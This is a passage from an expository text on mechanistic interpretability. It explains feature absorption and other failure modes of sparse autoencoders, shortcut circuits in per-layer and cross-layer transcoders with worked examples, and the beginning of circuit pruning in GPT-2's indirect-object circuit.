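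Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption. They first produced it with artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one feature, present 5% of the time, occur only alongside another that was present 25% of the time. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were still correct.

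*C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proves that L1 and TopK both favor absorption over separate latents when the reconstructions are equally good. If the other latent takes over a share α of "starts with S", then on "short" the general latent's activation is 1 − α and the other latent's is √(α² + 1). Their sum, the L1 penalty, is 2 when α is 0, 1.62 when α is 0.5 and 1.41 when α is 1, so even partial absorption lowers the penalty. L0 stays at 2 until α reaches 1 and then drops to 1, which allows a TopK SAE to use the freed latent to reduce its error elsewhere.

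### Missing first letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, mainly using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. They prompted the model to name the first letter of a word and, for each letter, trained a linear probe on the model's activations. They then found the latent that best matched each probe. In every SAE, these latents were worse than the probes at recognizing first letters.

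In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although a probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as latent 6510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S".

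To check whether the model used this component, the researchers ablated each latent and measured the effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. Latent 1085 had a far larger effect than any other. When they removed the "starts with S" component from it and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore still using the general feature to spell "short", but the SAE had put that feature inside a latent that appears to stand for a single word. An explanation built from these latents would be shallow because it would include the model's recognition of "short" but leave out the general feature.

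Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no choice of size or sparsity removed it. In SAEs with a low L0, first-letter latents tended to miss many words but were usually right when they fired. With a high L0, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

Missing a first letter is harmless, but someone who monitors a latent for deception could miss cases that a more specific latent has absorbed. The same incentive could affect other tools that use sparse latents, including transcoders and some readable reward models.

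Researchers now use first letters as a standard benchmark for absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts absorption as full when all the main latents for a letter are essentially inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the letter's direction. It measures partial absorption by how much other latents contribute when the main ones fall short. Both measures need a probe to define the right answer, so researchers cannot easily check for absorption in features they have not thought of.

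### Splitting and composition

Feature splitting also replaces a general latent with more specific ones, but it leaves no unexplained gaps. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L", which together cover the letter. They detect splits by training a probe on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. A large jump in accuracy from one latent to two suggests that the feature has split in two.

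They don't consider splitting a problem in itself, since a researcher can easily identify both halves and may even prefer them. Jin and colleagues are more critical. If a network has a single feature for mathematics and the SAE has only narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry", the explanation hides the concept the network uses.

Composition merges features that don't imply each other. An SAE might have one latent for "red triangle" rather than separate latents for "red" and "triangle", because a red triangle then needs one active latent instead of two. The network may well use the two features separately, since red things aren't always triangles. In absorption, by contrast, the specific feature always implies the general one, as "short" implies "starts with S".

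### When the limit on latents is too tight

Absorption leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but if the limit on L0 is too low, an SAE can also reduce its error by mixing features that merely tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this with artificial activations made from 50 randomly correlated features. An average of 11 features were present at once, so the true L0 was 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18.

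At 11, the latents matched the true features exactly. At 18, some latents mixed several features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was mixed, and those for the most frequent features were especially bad.

A small case from their proof shows why. Suppose feature a is present alone 40% of the time, a and b are present together 40% of the time, and neither is present the remaining 20%. Only one latent can fire at a time. If it points along a, the squared error is 0 when a is alone and 1 when b is also present, for an average of 0.4. If it points along 0.6a + 0.4b, which matches neither feature, the errors are 0.31 and 0.08, and the average falls to 0.15.

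The same thing happens with more features. Suppose a latent fires on an input where another feature is present but the budget is too small to include it. Tilting the latent's direction towards the missing feature by a small amount ε reduces the squared error on that input by roughly 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. On other inputs, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε², which is much smaller. A slight tilt therefore lowers the average error. When the budget is too low, this applies to almost every latent, so even an SAE that starts with the correct directions will move away from them.

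The proof uses a simplified SAE and predicts mixing whenever features compete for space. The trained SAEs differed slightly, in that uncorrelated features did not mix and features that rarely occurred together mixed with a negative sign. In a real model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature, which would make the latent hard to interpret and unpredictable to intervene on.

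Reconstruction error can't reveal this problem, because it can be lower for the wrong SAE. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting error against L0, which would lead them to reject the correct one. Raising L0 later in training may not fix the problem. When L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. This didn't happen when L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11.

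Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how similar the latents' directions are to one another, since latents that mix features have more similar directions. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, their estimate is about 200 to 250, and probes that used a few latents also worked best around there. They describe the method as better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

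In the earlier first-letter tests, single latents recognized first letters best at lower L0 values, about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warned against treating these values as optimal because the results varied by letter. The newer tests combined 16 latents and covered over 100 tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, it is fairly clear that a lower L0 does not reliably give a truer explanation.

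### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that sparsity is the wrong measure of simplicity. They propose choosing the SAE with the shortest description length among those that rebuild the activations equally well. A rough upper bound on the bits needed for one token is

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for each latent's strength and D is the number of latents. The logarithm is the cost of saying which latents are active. For a typical GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, this comes to about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations at the same precision would take 5,376.

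Optimizing for sparsity alone would favor absurdly large SAEs. An SAE with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but identifying the active latent would take about 2,000 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different sizes and sparsity levels to the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the densest had small fragments or blurry patterns. The latents of the SAE with the shortest description looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits. The SAEs described images rather than a network's activations, so there was no mechanism to compare the strokes with.

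Their argument about composition is easier to check. Suppose features A and B are each present 30% of the time. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has the lower L0, but its description length depends on how often the features occur together. The following example shows this, counting only the bits needed to record whether each latent is on.

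| How often A and B occur together | L0 with two latents | L0 with three latents | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| 25% (strongly correlated) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.76 | 1.38 |

Description length keeps the independent features separate, which L0 does not, but still merges features that usually occur together.

Minimizing description length helps against absorption only if the code takes the hierarchy of features into account. In one example, a general feature such as "animal" is present 25% of the time, and a specific one such as "bird" is present 5% of the time and only alongside it. If the code describes each latent separately, two correct latents take 1.10 bits and the absorbed version takes 1.01, so description length favors absorption too. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code that first says whether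 something is an animal and, only if it is, whether it is a bird. With this code, the correct latents take 0.99 bits, slightly less than the absorbed version.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that, in practice, description length can't be used to select an L0 for an SAE of a given size, because the method compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and changing L0 changes that error.

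### Dictionaries with levels

In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues built the hierarchy into the SAE itself with the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It arranges its latents in a fixed order and must rebuild the activations several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the earlier ones.

In the "short" example, suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is not. If the general latent stays off for "short", the small group reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If the general latent fires, the error is 1. The hole now increases the small group's error, but only if the two latents are in different groups.

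*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) makes the hierarchy explicit by arranging latents as parents and children. A child latent can fire only when its parent does, so if "short" is a child of "starts with S", it can't fire while "starts with S" is off. The tree also has to rebuild the activations level by level, much as a Matryoshka SAE does. On GPT-2, the Tree SAE roughly matched the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and both did clearly better than a TopK SAE. The Tree SAE also rebuilt the activations more accurately than either of the others.

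Cao and colleagues found that two latents can fire together without being parent and child. In one of their SAEs, a latent for times and days also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words looked like its child. They therefore require both latents' directions to also be similar to the direction that a probe finds for the child's concept. The Tree SAE had many more pairs that passed this test than other designs, though some of its pairs failed. It also had many latents that never fired, which the researchers attribute to its rigid structure.

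The study also gives a reason not to judge SAEs by reconstruction error alone. The Matching Pursuit SAE, another hierarchical design, had the lowest reconstruction error but did worse than the ordinary TopK SAE on both absorption and splitting.

### Comparing latents across inputs

The usual penalties look at one token at a time, so they can't take into account that a latent fires on "snake" and "sand" but not on "short". Jin and colleagues add a penalty that covers a whole batch of tokens. For each latent i, their method, C²R, finds the latent j with the most similar direction and adds a penalty proportional to

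ρ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative. ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch.

Suppose a batch has ten words that start with S, and one of them is "short". With separate latents, the two norms are √10 and 1, which add up to 4.16. With absorption, they are √9 and √2, which add up to 4.41. L1 reverses the order, giving 11 for separate latents and 10.41 for absorption. Separate latents also have directions at right angles, so ρ² and the penalty are both 0. With absorption, ρ² is 0.5 and the penalty is about 2.2.

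Jin and colleagues compared C²R with three other designs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaging results over five training runs. One of the designs was OrtSAE, which penalizes latents only for having similar directions. Composition is the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbor, and output match measures how well the model preserves its predictions when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

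| SAE | Absorption (lower is better) | Composition (lower is better) | Output match (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

The Matryoshka SAE reduced absorption most but slightly worsened the output match. C²R removed about two thirds of the absorption without worsening the match. OrtSAE did nearly as well as C²R on Gemma, and their margins of error overlap, which suggests that much of C²R's gain on Gemma may come from keeping directions apart rather than from comparing tokens. C²R had a clearer lead on Llama-3-8B, a larger Meta model, where its absorption score was 0.041 against OrtSAE's 0.098.

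C²R and the Matryoshka SAE also beat BatchTopK on a test of how well removing selected latents could stop a classifier from relying on a misleading pattern. BatchTopK scored 0.035, C²R 0.105 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.117. This is better evidence than the first-letter results alone that the new latents are more useful, although all three scores are low.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R's penalty may suppress one of two different features because their directions are similar. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbors, absorption fell further, to 0.026, but composition rose to 0.57 and the output match got worse.

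### Features that change between training runs

If latents stand for real features, training an SAE twice on the same model should produce much the same latents, but often it doesn't. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a stable core by retraining a Matryoshka SAE seven times. After each round, they kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the measured influence on the model's predictions. Of about 65,000 latents, only 197 were kept in both of the last two rounds. Even this core is not independent evidence of stability, because each round started with the encoder directions selected in the previous one.

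Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that the most important latents can be the least stable. They ranked latents by how much worse the model's predictions got when they removed each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. In the five models where this problem was clearest, a random set of 50 latents would include only 19 to 27 without a match, on average.

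They trace the instability to a few extremely large activations, which put 97% of the variation in GPT-2's middle layer along a single direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. If the signal along it has size 10, one latent pointing the right way needs an activation of 10. Two latents tilted 60 degrees to opposite sides need 10 each, and their sideways parts cancel out. Both solutions rebuild the signal exactly, and TopK penalizes neither as long as they fit the budget. The L1 penalty is 10 for the first solution and 20 for the second.

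Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE. The share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. This is a clear case of an extra simplicity penalty making an explanation more reproducible with almost no downside.

The runs agreed much better, but this does not show that the latents were more faithful. They agreed largely on latents partly aligned with the dominant direction, not on a single clean one. The number of these partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. L1 also favors absorption, so two runs could agree on a "starts with S" latent that leaves out "short". Delisle and Tan prefer a remedy that adds no penalty. They remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards,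 which raised agreement on the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

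## Transcoders that replace a network's steps with shortcuts

A sparse autoencoder describes what a network's activations contain at one place, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder is a sparse model that takes a layer's input and predicts its output, so researchers can study it in place of the layer's computation. The sparsity penalty can cause a transcoder to produce the right output through steps that the layer doesn't use.

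### From activations to computation

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer usually has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains thousands of neurons and processes each position in the text separately. In the simplest version, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The MLP adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input.

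Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a transcoder to minimize the average of

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

Here x is the MLP's input, TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction of the MLP's output, and z(x) is the list of latent activations. The second term is an L1 penalty on those activations. An SAE's loss has the same two parts, but an SAE reconstructs its own input.

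Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to trace how one latent affects another across an MLP. With SAEs, this can involve too many neurons to manage, and the answer holds only for the input studied. A test on one input might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether English surnames would activate it too. The direct effect of one transcoder latent on another is the first latent's activation times a fixed number, which researchers can read from the weights.

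Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE that rebuilds activations from understandable latents is a valid description of what those activations contain, even if it makes the computation awkward to follow. A transcoder also implies an account of how the network computes the output from the input. That account can be false even if every latent is understandable and the transcoder's predictions on ordinary data are all accurate, and the transcoder may then fail on unusual inputs.

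But training a transcoder to reproduce a computation can rule out some wrong answers. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at once. Each MLP output was therefore a sum of eight known directions, so they could check whether a method recovered them. They gave an SAE and a transcoder the same number of latents and the same sparsity. On average, the closest transcoder latent had a cosine similarity of 0.709 to a neuron's output direction, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. The SAE could have represented the true directions exactly, but it learned others that reconstructed the output fairly well.

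This is good evidence for transcoders over SAEs, but the network was sparse by design, so a sparsity penalty pushed the transcoder towards the network's actual computation. Olah's example shows what can happen when the penalty favors a computation the layer doesn't perform.

### Memorizing an input that the layer never memorized

Olah's layer turns every number in a list into its absolute value. Two neurons for each number do this exactly:

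yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The training data consisted of lists of numbers, each either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learned almost exactly the same neurons.

Olah then replaced 5% of the training inputs with a single list, p, which has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The layer didn't change and treats p like any other list. But the transcoder learned a latent, which Olah calls a datapoint feature, that fires on p and outputs all of p at once. The latents for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

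For example, suppose a datapoint latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. The latent for x₁ then becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and the latents for x₂ and x₃ change in the same way.

| First three inputs | Correct output | Output with datapoint latent | Active latents without it | Active latents with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
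| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |

Memorizing p saves two active latents each time p appears. The transcoder is now badly wrong when only two of the three numbers are present, but this adds little to the average error if such inputs are rare.

If p makes up a share r of the data and each active latent adds λ to the penalty, a datapoint latent for p lowers the average penalty by 2rλ per input. This reduction is zero without a penalty and negligible if p is not repeated. It depends only on the product of r and λ, which fits Olah's finding, from varying both, that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determined whether datapoint latents formed.

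Language models probably memorize some text, and for that text a datapoint latent would be accurate. The transcoder's output on a text it has memorized can't show whether the model memorized it too, because the output is correct either way.

### Matching how a layer responds to changes

Olah's proposed remedy compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. A layer's Jacobian is a table whose entries each give the change in one output per unit change in one input. Near p, the first three rows and columns of the absolute-value layer's Jacobian have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. With the datapoint latent from the example, a small increase in any of the three inputs raises all three outputs equally, so the same nine entries of the transcoder's Jacobian are all 1.

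Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the squared differences between the two tables. Here the outputs on p are identical, but the penalty is 6 because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Computing full Jacobians for a real MLP would take a lot of compute, so Olah compares the responses to changes in random directions, which is equivalent on average. In the toy model, this removed the datapoint latent, though the latents for the first three numbers were still slightly inaccurate.

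A transcoder can partly get around this test by using latents that have steep slopes but are barely active. Such latents have a large effect on the Jacobian but add little to an L1 penalty. Olah reduced the problem with a tanh-based penalty, which levels off as activations grow and so behaves more like L0.

A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's may not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other features, its Jacobian will contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. Olah considers the small components a by-product of superposition that a transcoder shouldn't copy. He calls the whole note preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it.

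Sparsity itself limits how closely a transcoder's Jacobian can match the original network's. Each active latent responds to change along one input direction and writes along one output direction, so a transcoder with five active latents can respond to change along at most five independent directions. On p, the correct Jacobian needs three such directions, and the single datapoint latent supplies only one. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that as transcoders for an 18-layer model grew, their Jacobians seemed to match the original's less well. Their alternative replaces latents with units that each apply a whole linear map when active. At the same L0, it matched the Jacobian substantially better.

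They also give addition as a more familiar example of the problem. Transcoders broke it down into "lookup table" latents, each for a single fact, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5." Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. The lookup table is correct as arithmetic, but Lindsey and colleagues think it misses that structure.

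### Latents that write to many layers

Ordinary transcoders have a safeguard against shortcuts, because each one replaces a single layer and has to match the original activations after that layer. Olah compares this to making two sorting programs agree on the contents of memory after every step, which probably makes them the same program. Cross-layer transcoders relax this safeguard because, although they also have to match every layer's output, they can compute it from information available several layers earlier.

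Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this design in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For example, the predicted MLP output of layer 5 is the sum of what the latents at layers 1 to 5 write to it.

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to avoid repeated steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced its computation as a graph of latents. With one transcoder per layer, the graph contained a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen latents only activated more Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with latents in the first layer. The average path from input to output was 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

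The shorter path may leave something out. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents it.

To test the transcoder more generally, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original model and in its replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew significantly over further layers. Ordinary reconstruction errors also build up from layer to layer, so the growing discrepancies don't show that the replacement skips steps. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which compares transcoders with a method that decomposes a network's weights, suggests a related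 check. It notes that a faithful set of transcoders should score about the same whether each one receives the original model's activations or activations that include errors from earlier transcoders.

### A two-step calculation done in one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand so that they would know exactly which steps it used. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

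e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The value of e is 1 if a is true and b is false, and f covers the reverse. Together they compute a XOR b, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only when both XORs are true. For example, if a and d are true and b and c are false, then e and h are 1, and so is i.

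The team trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents available per layer. Both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second transcoder read the intermediate values e to h and fired only when the whole expression was true, as the real second layer does.

With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder used eight first-layer latents and no second-layer latents. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected a case in which one XOR was false.

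This explanation is shallow because it omits a step that the network depends on. If researchers delete the second-layer neuron or cut the connection between the two layers, the network can no longer compute the answer. But in the transcoder's explanation, the answer comes directly from a, b, c and d, without the intermediate values.

### Why extra writes are cheap

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for each latent is

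λ tanh(c × ‖W‖ × activation)

where c is a constant and W is a list of everything the latent writes, with its output directions for all layers joined end to end. The length of the joined list grows slowly as the latent writes to more layers.

Suppose a latent with an activation of 1 writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers. Joined into one list, the four directions have length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. If four separate latents, each with an activation of 1, wrote one of these directions each, their lengths would add up to 4. Leaving tanh aside, the penalty on the single latent is therefore half the total penalty on the four.

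The tanh function increases the single latent's advantage. With c = 1, the penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96, for the single latent and 4 × tanh(1), or 3.05, for the four separate ones. A TopK limit counts only active latents, so the extra writes don't count toward it.

In a two-step calculation, some first-layer latents must be active anyway to rebuild the first layer's output. If one of them also writes to the second layer, its length rises from 1 to 1.41. Adding a separate second-layer latent raises the total to 2. The arithmetic is the same for feature absorption in SAEs, where the penalty is 1.41 for a merged latent and 2 for two correct ones.

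Lange and colleagues argue that this biases cross-layer transcoders towards shortcuts. But counting active latents in their own example gives a more complicated picture:

| Explanation of the Boolean network | Average active latents per input | Includes the second step |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each real neuron | 1.25 | Yes |
| The trained cross-layer transcoder | About 2 | No |
| One latent for each input combination that activates any neuron | 0.75 | No |

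The sparsest explanation in the table is a shortcut, as their argument predicts. However, the shortcut that training found has more active latents than the true mechanism, so by this measure the penalty can't be the only reason training found it. A shortcut may also be easier to learn, because the first-layer latents already have access to all four inputs.

Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length for each layer separately and adding the results, so that writing to four layers counts as 4 instead of 2. They hadn't tested this, but Hansen, commenting on an online version of the work, had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models. The change made little difference to how active latents were spread across the layers and made the constant inside tanh harder to set.

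The tanh function may explain why. With c = 1, the change raises the penalty on the single latent only from 0.96 (tanh(2)) to just under 1 (tanh(4)), while the total penalty on four separate latents is still 3.05. A fix might therefore have to apply tanh separately to the latent's write to each layer. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones.

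### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If cross-layer transcoders favor shortcuts in real language models, they should rely disproportionately on early latents. Lange and colleagues tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2. They trained both types of transcoder with 10,000 latents per layer, of which an average of about 12 to 15 were active. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. They trained all the per-layer transcoders jointly, as they did the cross-layer one, so joint training alone doesn't explain the difference.

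They then used existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B to trace which latents contributed to the model's most likely next word. In the per-layer graphs, contributions built up fairly steadily from the first layer to the last. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. The paper's text lists 60 prompts, but a figure caption lists 45. The two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different projects, so this comparison is less well controlled than the one on GPT-2.

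Both results fit the shortcut theory, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder could also produce them. If a model computes "Copenhagen" in the first layer and only repeats it after that, one early latent that writes to every later layer is a fair summary. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that persists can look just like a shortcut past the intermediate layers. To tell them apart, they recommend interrupting what one layer passes to the next in the original model. The behaviour should survive if later layers only repeat the feature, but break if they transform it into something else.

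### Two accounts of one software license

One prompt shows how much the two types of transcoder can differ. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT License, a common software license, and predicts "sell" with near certainty.

In the per-layer graph, two groups of late latents combine to produce this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, including "build", "bake" and "move". This suggests that the model uses general grammatical patterns, with a small memorized correction that selects the right verb.

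Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph to the present-tense latents. The graph's important latents connected mainly to latents in the first two layers, many of which simply identify a word. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had looked up the whole phrase from memory.

The team checked that the present-tense latents were not specific to the license. The latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When they pushed the latents in the opposite direction, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". Doing the same with a made-up license also changed the verb form.

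This is fairly strong evidence that Gemma responds to a general present-tense direction, even in text it has memorized. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces "sell", because changing the activations can have an effect through a route the model doesn't usually use. Lange and colleagues accept that Gemma might use a lookup table here, in which case the cross-layer graph would be right and the per-layer transcoders would have added an intermediate step that Gemma doesn't use. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the disagreement shows only that at least one graph is incomplete or wrong.

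The shortcut theory doesn't obviously predict that cross-layer transcoders would fail on memorized sequences, which should be the easiest case for a lookup table. Lange mentions this failure and says the team can't yet explain it.

### If the outputs always agree

Readers of the work questioned whether a skipped step matters when the outputs are right. One argued that an unfaithful explanation is a problem only if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the Boolean transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should pass such a test, but said passing it isn't enough. Like the two sorting programs described earlier, two models could multiply numbers correctly by different methods, and their outputs would match on every input.

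A hand-built shortcut for the Boolean network shows how little some tests of unfamiliar inputs can reveal. Give it four latents, one for each true combination. The latent for the earlier example, in which a and d are true, is

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

and the other three have different signs. The four latents add up to exactly the network's final answer, i, for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions that neither was designed for. The two diverge only further out. If a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.

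We can tell the network and the shortcut apart on ordinary inputs by intervening on the intermediate values. If we set e to h to zero, the network always outputs 0, but the shortcut still outputs the original answer. Jacobian matching would also detect the difference, but only if it compared how i changes with the intermediate values, because within the usual range, small changes in a, b, c and d have the same effect in the network and the shortcut.

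Even if the shortcut predicts the answers well, it would mislead someone who wanted to disable one of the XORs or needed to know whether a model computes an answer in stages or recalls it.

### Comparing transcoders with a model's own neurons

The correct steps in a real model aren't known, but researchers can check whether transcoder latents correspond to its neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) compared transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only an MLP's most active neurons for each token.

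Transcoders rebuilt the MLP's output more accurately than the neuron-based replacement did. But once the researchers trained a small linear correction for the remaining neurons, the neuron-based replacement kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of the output that transcoders rebuild correctly therefore seems to have little influence on what the model does.

Many latents were near copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions as those neurons. In late layers, these latents often accounted for over half of all latent activations. They also accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. In Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The similarity was about the same using only the neuron-like latents, but only about 0.05 using only the remaining latents.

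Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied two cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more of its output a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from (correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93). They suggest that connections across layers may not be faithful to the original model, but call this evidence preliminary. The evidence is hard to interpret because a latent that correctly summarizes the work of several layers needn't resemble a neuron in any one of them.

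The Jacobian comparison also favors neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, though a useful feature might be a combination of neurons. Transcoders were much better than single neurons at isolating specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases tested, the best transcoder latent activated most strongly on the phrase itself, which was true of almost no single neurons.

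When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons also responded to other words, such as "transparent" and "teddy". A transcoder combined a few neurons into latents that responded specifically to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model itself represents such features.

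## Pruned circuits that leave out redundant parts

A transcoder replaces part of a network with new latents, which may reach the right output differently from the network. A circuit avoids that risk because it consists of the network's own parts. Researchers start with the whole network and prune whatever a particular behaviour doesn't seem to need. The pruned circuit may leave out components that contribute to the behaviour, especially when several do the same job.

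### The indirect-object circuit

One of the best-known circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that starts with Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and works in three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer later heads' attention away from "John". The last group, called name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

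To test the circuit, the researchers knocked out every head outside it by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that had three unrelated names. They measured performance, F, as the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The full model's average F was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

They proposed three criteria for a good circuit. Here M is the full model, C is the circuit, and K is any subset of the circuit's parts.

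- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same parts, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K.
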